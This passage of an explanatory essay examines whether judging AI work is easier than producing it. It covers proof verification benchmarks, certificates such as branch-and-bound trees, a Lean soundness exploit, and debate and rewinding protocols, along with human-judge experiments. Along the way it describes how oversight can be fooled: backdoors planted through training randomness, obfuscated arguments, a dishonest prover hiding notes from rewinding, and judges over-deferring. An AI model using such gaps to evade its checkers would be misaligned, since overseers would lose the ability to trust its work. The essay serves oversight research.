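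Leike accepts part of the objection, saying in the 2022 essay that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would pass the training code. Leike also doubts that evaluating code is always easier than writing it when the evaluator can't run it. If the code might be dangerous, writing a new version from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

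### Sport, shopping and scientific papers

Leike argues from everyday examples that most work is easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't have built. Employers judge their staff's work in much less time than the work takes.

The spectator relies on a scoreboard, which applies stated rules, and the phone shopper compares finished products. Neither has to show that no better move or phone was possible. The shopper also needs a way to judge the products' quality. Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. They often contain less of the active ingredient than they should, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out. Leike also mentions signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate.

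Everyday experience may be a biased sample too. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that people tend to outsource tasks whose results they can judge. If so, they seldom encounter work that is hard to judge and may underestimate how much of it there is.

Academic research is the closest of Leike's examples to the work that AI systems would do. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of their decisions to accept or reject. They agreed 94 per cent of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers.

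The 77 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because such conferences reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. If they instead disagreed about 23 per cent of all papers, each would reject 46 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Leike acknowledges that reviews are noisy and argues only that they also contain a meaningful signal, which the figures support. But agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two committees with the same prejudice will also agree, as did the judges who all thought that a route with a crossing must be longer.

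Leike separately argues that if alignment research weren't easier to judge than to produce, somebody who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a good reason to think people can eventually judge such research, at least when other people wrote it. It doesn't show that they can do so quickly, or when they can't trust the author.

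Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who hopes to automate alignment research, points out that researchers who read a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, and then have to rely more on the work itself. Carlsmith is optimistic about judging research that people can test by experiment or formal proof. Conceptual research is harder to judge because people can do little except think about it, and they already disagree about which alignment research is good.

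### Easy to check, or only easier?

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* grants that alignment research might be easier to evaluate than to produce, but objects that evaluating it is currently difficult. This distinction between relative and absolute difficulty helps explain a disagreement between Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback.

In the post comparing their views, Wentworth guesses that most of his differences with Christiano about AI come from one belief. He describes Christiano as thinking that checking solutions is generally easy, so delegation generally works and it makes sense to delegate alignment research to AI. Christiano might not put it that way.

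Wentworth thinks delegation usually goes wrong in ways people don't notice. In-depth research into almost any object in Wentworth's home, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, would probably reveal faults well worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment research by AI systems to have hidden faults for the same reason.

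The difficulty is that nobody can write down exactly what would make a refrigerator the best one for a particular buyer. Even a formal proof wouldn't settle the matter, because the buyer couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about what they value. Wentworth makes a similar point about code from a contractor, where stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. The exam timetable with a missing rule was a simple case of the same problem. This isn't a dispute about complexity theory, since Wentworth puts the chance that P equals NP at only 10 to 15 per cent.

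One commenter on the post replies that a shopper doesn't need a perfect refrigerator. Popular products often contain clever ideas that the buyer would never have thought of, and people gain a great deal from not having to invent everything themselves. Buyers' checks do miss hidden faults, but it doesn't follow that a buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than they could find out what is wrong with this one.

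Whether incomplete checking is good enough depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose a person takes 10 hours to produce an answer and has a 2 per cent chance of leaving a serious fault in it. Suppose also that checking an AI system's answer takes 1 hour, that one in ten of the system's answers has a serious fault, and that the checker misses 40 per cent of the faulty ones. The chance of accepting a faulty answer is then 4 per cent. Delegating saves 9 hours, not counting the work of replacing rejected answers, but adds 2 percentage points of risk. It is worthwhile only if a serious fault does less harm than losing 450 hours of work.

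A disappointing refrigerator is well below that limit, but a mistake in research that shapes the next generation of AI systems could be far above it, even though checking takes a tenth of the time in this example. Wentworth still sees a real chance that people could successfully hand most alignment research to AI, but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

### How much checking people can afford

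Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks scalable oversight will matter more for systems that take a great many actions, each of which a person could understand given enough time, than for systems whose actions nobody could understand. People often describe it as a way to supervise the second kind. Supervisors don't have time to study every action fully, so they have to decide how much effort to put into each one. That effort determines how subtle a flaw they can detect, and a good oversight method lets them detect more with the same effort.

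A reviewer who must approve 2,000 exam timetables in a 40-hour week has 72 seconds for each. If checking whether two exams clash takes five seconds, the reviewer can check only 14 of the 780 pairs in a 40-exam timetable. A program can check all 780, but the reviewer still has only 72 seconds to notice any problem that nobody wrote a rule about.

If a system must wait for approval before each risky action, slow reviews delay it even when there are enough reviewers to handle every action.

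If Shlegeris is right, experiments should measure how many flaws people find as they spend more time looking. Most of the puzzle experiments show only how well people do with one amount of time. The volunteers who chose between four routes often took only a few seconds, and nobody knows how well they would have done in five minutes. But in the knapsack experiments, people who spent longer on an attempt were no more likely to find the best load.

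### Whether people resemble the quick checker

The theory assumes a quick checker that is a computer and never skips a line. People are least like this when checking long lists of rules, because their attention lapses, but that hardly matters if a program can do the checking. A program can also compare two routes or loads by computing their totals. Whether people can check quickly and reliably therefore matters mostly where nobody can write the program, because the rules are incomplete or there is no agreed score. People can help in those cases, for example by noticing that a student has three exams in one day, but the puzzle experiments rarely test this ability.

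The theory doesn't guarantee a quick way to check that no better answer exists. Judging from the small knapsacks, people will probably have the most trouble ruling out a small improvement on an answer that is already very good.

### Models checking mathematical proofs

Recent studies have measured how well AI models judge difficult work, partly because developers hope to use models as checkers. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical competitions. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. They found 58 per cent of the steps correct.

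Each model then judged its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues compared the model's "solve rate", the share of steps it got right, with its "verification rate", the share of steps on which its verdict matched the experts'. The verification rate was higher for nearly all problems. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks.

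This comparison sets a low bar for the checker. A model that marked every step as correct without reading any would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. To get a higher verification rate, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

A model can judge most steps correctly and still miss more than half of the errors, which are what checking is meant to find. The accuracy figures that Pandit and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4, across all three models' solutions, imply that it accepted more than 97 per cent of the correct steps but caught only about 44 per cent of the wrong ones. It would still have agreed with the experts on about 75 per cent of all steps, well above the 58 per cent that were correct.

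GPT-5 was much better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, while the weakest models accepted almost everything. Models that solved hard problems better also tended to check solutions better. The researchers suggest that a checker may need some ability to solve such problems, which would limit how far a weak checker could supervise a strong solver. Franco's knapsack experiment gave tentative evidence of the same link between solving and judging in people.

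Checking also took people a long time. The experts spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review, even though they had the official solutions to help them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a solution. This doesn't refute Leike's principle, because the experts might have needed even longer to solve the problems themselves. But checking can be easier than solving for a person and still take far longer than the AI system took to produce the work.

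### Models judging research proposals

Research proposals are harder to judge than proofs because there may be no way to tell which of two proposals is better without doing the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could identify the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only labels given with strong confidence. They estimate that a human researcher would match the labels on 77 per cent of the 92 pairs of proposals that remained. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 per cent.

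With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only weak evidence that Fable 5 has any skill at this. Coin tosses would score at least as well about 4 per cent of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels also record the researchers' preferences, not which proposals would have produced useful results. The test didn't compare judging proposals with writing them, so it can't show which is easier. It does show that people with relevant experience disagree fairly often even under favourable conditions, which makes it harder to train a model on their judgments.

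In a larger test, *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models were too generous. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and used the original reviewers' soundness scores as labels. On average, the 12 models approved weak proposals 74 per cent of the time. Telling the models to be stricter mostly made them reject more good proposals and didn't make them better at distinguishing good from bad.

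### How far puzzles can stand in for real work

Puzzles are in some ways easier to judge than the work people would want to oversee. A route has an exact length and a knapsack problem has fully specified rules, whereas reviewers of a research plan may disagree about what counts as success. The routes and loads in the experiments also came from people or simple programs, and nobody had a reason to make them misleading. If people make mistakes under these conditions, they might do worse with research.

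However, the participants were mostly untrained students or volunteers, and they often had only seconds to decide. A professional reviewer may have years of experience, spend hours on a decision, run tests and consult colleagues. But expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem, as the studies of spreadsheet inspectors and mathematicians showed.

The low scores for choosing between routes by eye are probably the least relevant to real oversight, because participants may have rushed and a supervisor would normally have the route lengths. Missed violations are more relevant to anyone who has to read long documents, since professionals also have lapses of attention.

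The difficulty of ruling out a better answer is likely to carry over best to overseeing AI, because it comes mainly from the number of possibilities. Even with hours instead of seconds, a person would leave nearly all the routes through 50 towns untried. In an experiment, a solver can show that the participant missed a better route, but a supervisor who approves an AI system's research plan may never find out that there was a better one, and so may not learn from the mistake.

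## Bounds, proofs and assistance that make an answer checkable

A supervisor can sometimes confirm, without trying the alternatives, that no better answer exists. This requires the system that supplies the answer to also supply a bound, a proved limit that no answer can beat. An answer that reaches the bound is the best possible. If an answer falls short, the gap between it and the bound is the most it could be improved.

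### A limit that no answer can beat

In the three-item knapsack from earlier, the weight limit is 10, A weighs 6 and is worth 30, and B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 20. We can get an upper bound on the value of a load by letting the packer cut items into pieces. The best load is then easy to find by adding items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, and cutting the last one to fit. All of A gives 30, and the remaining 4 units hold four fifths of B, worth 16, for a total of 46. Every load of whole items is still allowed, so none can be worth more than 46.

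B and C together are worth 40, so they are at most 6 below the best. The bound alone doesn't show that they are the best. (All three values happen to be multiples of 10, so no load can be worth 41 to 46, and rounding down would settle the matter. Most instances have less tidy numbers.)

A solver can close the gap by splitting the loads into those with A and those without it. As shown earlier, a load with A is worth at most 30 and a load without it at most 40, so no load is worth more than 40. Programmers call this method branch and bound, and its record is a tree. Each fork splits a group of answers in two, and each branch ends in a leaf, a group whose bound shows that it contains nothing better than the best answer found. A checker has to confirm that the forks leave no answers out and that the bound at each leaf is right, but doesn't need to know how the solver chose the forks.

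For routes, a bound is a length that no route can be shorter than. In the earlier example of the 10-centimetre square, circles of radius 5 centimetres around the four corners touch but don't overlap. Every route covers at least 5 centimetres inside each circle to reach the corner and at least 5 more to leave it. That makes at least 10 centimetres per corner, so no route is shorter than 40 centimetres. The route around the sides is 40 centimetres long, so it is the shortest possible.

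The fifth point, E, lies 1 centimetre inside the middle of side A–B and needs only one more circle. E is 5.099 centimetres from both A and B, so its circle can have a radius of 0.099 centimetres. This raises the bound to 40.198 centimetres, the length of the route A–E–B–C–D–A. Someone with a good ruler could check this proof without looking at the other 11 routes.

### How large the trees can get

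Each new level of forks can double the number of leaves. Suppose there are 21 items, each with a weight of 2 and a value of 2, and the weight limit is 21. Ten items fit, for a total value of 20, but half of an eleventh item raises the bound to 21. Fixing one item as in or out doesn't lower the bound, because the other items can still fill the knapsack. The bound falls to 20 only after the solver has put ten items in or left eleven out. A tree built this way has 352,716 leaves. With 41 items and a limit of 41, it has about 270 billion.

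A person can see the answer at once, because every load has an even weight and so can't weigh 21. A claim that needs a huge tree may therefore still have a short proof of a different kind. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) show that cleverer splits don't always help. They constructed a packing problem, a set cover problem and a TSP for which the tree must be exponentially large, even if the solver can split on conditions such as "at most three of these items" or "at least four".

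Such problems needn't be contrived. *Comb inequalities for typical Euclidean TSP instances* (2020) proves that, with a standard family of bounds, the tree for $n$ random points in a square almost surely has at least

$$e^{\Omega(n/\log^6 n)}$$

leaves, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This is nearly exponential when $n$ is enormous, but it says almost nothing about the sizes that people solve. For 85,900 points, $n/\log^6 n$ is only about 0.04.

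### Two proofs that nobody could read

*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the shortest route through these cities is 142,382,641 units long. The cities are points from a chip application at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. A heuristic program had already found a route of this length but couldn't show that it was the shortest.

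The proof starts from a bound like the one with circles, strengthened by 18,312 conditions that every route satisfies. One simple kind of condition is that a route must cross the boundary of any group of points at least twice if some points lie outside the group. The resulting bound is 963 units below the length of the route, a gap of 0.0007 per cent, which would be close enough for almost any practical purpose. A search tree closes the gap because the bound at every leaf is above 142,382,640. All distances are whole numbers, so no route can be shorter than 142,382,641.

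The second proof concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with $a^2+b^2=c^2$. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

The question is a 3SAT problem. A true/false variable records which group each number is in, and each triple gives two clauses, which prevent its three variables from being all true or all false. For the numbers up to 7,824, a valid grouping is a certificate that a computer can check in a second. For the numbers up to 7,825, the solver had to rule out every grouping, and it did so by splitting the problem into a million cases.

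| | Shortest route through 85,900 points | No valid grouping of 1 to 7,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time to find the proof | over 136 years | about 4 years (35,000 hours) |
| Processor time to check it | 569 hours | about 16,000 hours |
| Size of the proof | 32 megabytes | almost 200 terabytes |

Checking that the route was the shortest took 569 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of the time needed to prove it. Nearly all of that time went on checking 826 unusual conditions, while the bounds at the leaves took 70 seconds. Checking the Pythagorean proof took almost half as long as finding it. The proof was 200 terabytes, too large to share reasonably, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it, but rebuilding it takes another 13,000 hours.

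*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the Pythagorean result, using a program that its developers had formally proved correct. The check took 2,608 days of processor time (about 62,600 hours), longer than the original search. Checking a claim that something doesn't exist can therefore take more work than solving the problem, even for a computer.

In the Pythagorean problem, every valid grouping of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't join either group. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the two triples, but only the computer search shows that every valid grouping splits the four numbers this way.

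### What is left for a person

A person who relies on such a proof still has to decide whether to trust the checker, and has to read the statement it proves to see whether it is the right one.

A checker can be much simpler than the solver. The checker for the 85,900-point problem has 6,646 lines and doesn't rely on the solver's arithmetic. If the solver supplies slightly wrong numbers, the checker adjusts them, as one could shrink overlapping circles, so the solver's mistakes can weaken the bound but not make it false. For the Pythagorean problem, the program that writes out the formula has 19 lines, so a person can confirm by hand that the formula expresses the right question.

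Lean, the proof checker mentioned earlier, serves the same purpose for general mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude used it to write a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

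The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because of a fault described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The security company produced a tiny fake proof of the same theorem that Lean marked as correct. Lean had two ways of evaluating a command that cuts a piece out of a text. Given an extremely distant position, one returned nothing and the other returned the whole text. This contradiction made the fake proof possible, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

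The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The fake proof also required people to trust Lean's compiler, which anyone could have seen from an extra axiom in the list that Lean prints on request. Someone who looked only for the check mark would have missed this and accepted the fake. The Lean team corrected the mismatch within five days.

Reading the statement can be harder than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's result on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The result came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Similarly, a proof that a delivery route is the shortest relies on the distances in a file. If somebody mistyped one of them, there may be a shorter route even if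 the proof is flawless.

### Pointing at a flaw and splitting up the work

Much of the work that people want to oversee has no computable bound and no formal statement. In these cases, assistance is meant to reduce how much judges have to examine. One method is critique, in which a second system looks for a flaw and points it out. Checking the 40-exam timetable by hand means comparing 780 pairs of exams, but if a critic names a clash, the judge only has to check that pair.

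*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare AI models. One model sets a mathematical question and another answers it. A critic may then claim that a particular step is wrong, that the question itself is faulty, or that the answer is too obscure to check. A panel of other models judges only that claim, so nobody has to certify a whole solution, and people decide only when the panel disagrees.

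Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives the critic may still be wrong. The better the critic is at finding flaws, the stronger the evidence that a surviving answer is correct.

Critics can also raise false alarms, so some systems test each criticism before a person sees it. In OSVerify, which Liu describes, one AI agent suggests possible errors and another tries to confirm them. It found an error in a number theory paper that three other AI systems had missed over 12 rounds of review. It also found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts that OpenAI had released. Liu helped develop the system and chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often it misses errors.

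A judge may also accept a bad criticism because its conclusion is right. The FindTheFlaws collection includes arguments about whether a computer program works. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to explain what was wrong with flawed arguments, and their explanations matched the reference explanations 60 per cent of the time. For arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the experts' explanations matched 26 per cent of the time and the best AI model's matched 40 per cent. Experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the mismatches may be differences of opinion.

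Another method is to break the work into parts. In FindTheFlaws, specialists who checked solutions sentence by sentence identified the error in 85 per cent of flawed sentences about surgery and 87 per cent of those about Lojban, an invented language. A clinician judging whole solutions to medical questions identified the error in only 34 per cent of the flawed ones. This fits the idea that smaller parts are easier to judge, but the comparison is weak because the questions were different and the surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three clinicians.

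Splitting also requires a check that the parts cover the whole. In the second check of the Pythagorean proof, confirming that the million cases covered every possibility took only 12 minutes. Checking the cases themselves took longer, and every one had to be right, because a single wrong case could hide a valid grouping. People can't check a million cases, but they might not have to if somebody else knows which one is wrong.

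### A debate about a route

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose one system says A–B–C–E–D–A is the shortest route through the five points, and its opponent offers A–E–B–C–D–A as a shorter one. The judge confirms that this route visits every point, then adds up the distances. The new route is 40.2 centimetres long and the old one is 50.6, so the opponent wins.

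Now suppose the first system proposes the 40.2-centimetre route, and the opponent again says that a better one exists but has none to show. The opponent may simply have failed to find it, so the first system has to argue for its "no". It can do so with a chain of claims:

1. No two of the five circles overlap.
2. Every route therefore covers at least twice the radius of each circle.
3. Twice the sum of the radii is 40.198 centimetres.
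4. No route is shorter than that.

The opponent has to say which claim is false. If it says that the circles around B and E overlap, the judge measures the distance between those two points, gets 5.099 centimetres, and sees that this equals the sum of the two radii, so the circles don't overlap. The judge has to examine only one of the ten pairs of circles, and would still have to examine only one if there were 85,900 points and about 3.7 billion pairs.

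Circles alone are seldom enough on larger problems, so the first system would need a tree of cases. It might claim that no shorter route uses the link A–B and that no shorter route avoids it. The opponent picks a half to dispute, the first system splits that half again, and so on until they reach a leaf with one bound for the judge to check. Because the debate follows a single path, it passes through only about 20 forks in an evenly balanced tree with a million leaves.

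This is why debate is so powerful in theory. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can use it to settle any problem that a computer can solve, however long the computer takes, provided the memory required grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That includes the question of whether a shorter route exists.

The method works only if the opponent knows where the error is. Suppose a balanced tree has a million leaves and one is wrong, and the opponent suspects a mistake but can't locate it. If it picks a branch at random at each fork, it has a one in a million chance of reaching the bad leaf. At any other leaf, the judge finds a correct bound and sides with the wrong answer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The opponent could also win by showing a shorter route, but finding one may be as hard as the original problem.

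### What the theory assumes about the judge

Debate is a variant of an older idea, the interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted "prover" answers questions from a weak "verifier", who then accepts or rejects a claim. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, write that debate also assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI system can be trusted.

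When the distances are known, a classic theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can in principle convince a verifier even that no shorter route exists, without a second debater. But the theorem requires an explicit description of the whole computation, which nobody can give if some of the steps are human judgments. The theory of debate therefore treats human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that returns an answer to any question.

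Human judges fit this assumption least, because an oracle gives the same answer every time and its answers count as correct by definition. People make mistakes and contradict themselves. Even their consistent answers may be wrong, like those of the volunteers who thought that a route with a crossing must be longer. A perfect protocol would guarantee only the conclusion that follows from people's answers, even when those answers contain mistakes like this one.

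### One untrusted system instead of two

Chen and colleagues tried to do without the truthful debater while still allowing for human judgment. This is impossible for computations in general. If the outcome depends on every one of a million human answers, a verifier who skips any of them could miss the one that matters. They therefore consider "robust" computations, whose outcome stays the same if a small share of the answers change. (They also have a method for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure.)

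Robustness makes spot checks useful. If an outcome would not change when up to 5 per cent of the answers were changed in any way, a prover who claims a false outcome must have misreported more than 5 per cent of them. Checking 60 answers at random catches at least one false report about 95 per cent of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. The prover also has to show that the reported answers lead to the claimed outcome, which is the more technical part of the proof.

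Spot checks fail if the prover can adapt its reports to the questions. Guan and colleagues prevent this by rewinding the prover. Because the prover is an AI model running on a computer, the verifier can save the model's state, ask one question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model then answers the second question with no memory of the first. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

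The main theorem concerns computations whose outcome stays the same when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the black-box answers change. After reading the description of the computation once, a verifier can check any number of its outcomes, using roughly $1/\varepsilon$ black-box answers for each. An honest prover always succeeds, while a dishonest one, however powerful, gets a false outcome accepted with probability at most 1/3, which ten independent repetitions reduce to about 1 in 59,000. The verifier's own work depends on $\varepsilon$ and the lengths of the input and output, but barely on the size of the computation.

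In a test, the verifier needed about 76 answers from a black box, while the largest computation used about 67 million. The black box was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, not a person. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation used more than about seven million answers. If the 76 answers were a random sample, the stated error rate of less than one in a trillion would require the outcomes of the test computations to stay the same even when about 30 per cent of the answers were changed.

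Many important verdicts are not robust. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so one bad passage overturns the verdict. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which reduces random slips but doesn't make this verdict robust. If 11 people judge each of 1,000 passages, changing six of the 11,000 answers can still reverse it. The new methods are better suited to questions where small faults don't matter, such as whether a large majority of the passages are acceptable.

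### What happened when people were the judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as early supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, people then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

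The gain from debate is statistically significant, but tossing a coin would have raised the judges' accuracy to 50 per cent, which is more than half of the gain. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why they started below 50 per cent. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 with the adviser, so the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance.

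Voting did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by majority vote, the result was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the second figure to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Confidence was a fairly useful guide to who was right. Among judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all the judges in that analysis.

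Each side in these debates had three turns of at most 100 words, and the debates ended with the judge's overall impression. The debaters didn't have to narrow their disagreement to one step that the judge could check. The experiment therefore tests whether the truth is more persuasive, and provides little evidence about the step-by-step procedure in the theorems.

Other results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a text that only they can read. Short debates about reading passages had not helped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses AI judges, cites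 a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Judges can also defer too much to a system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model's initial answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People scored 55 per cent on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its initial answer.

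According to the published figures, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. But people failed to choose the model's answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right, so overall they were right less often than the model's initial answers.

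Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, also written by an AI model. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall, with 73 per cent right compared with 69 per cent. In a second study, people searched the internet to check a different model's answers. Their confidence in its answers rose, even when the answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. People may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Someone who knows the answers to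 20 per cent of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, of which 75 per cent are right, will score 80 per cent without detecting any flaw in the model's reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can already answer themselves.
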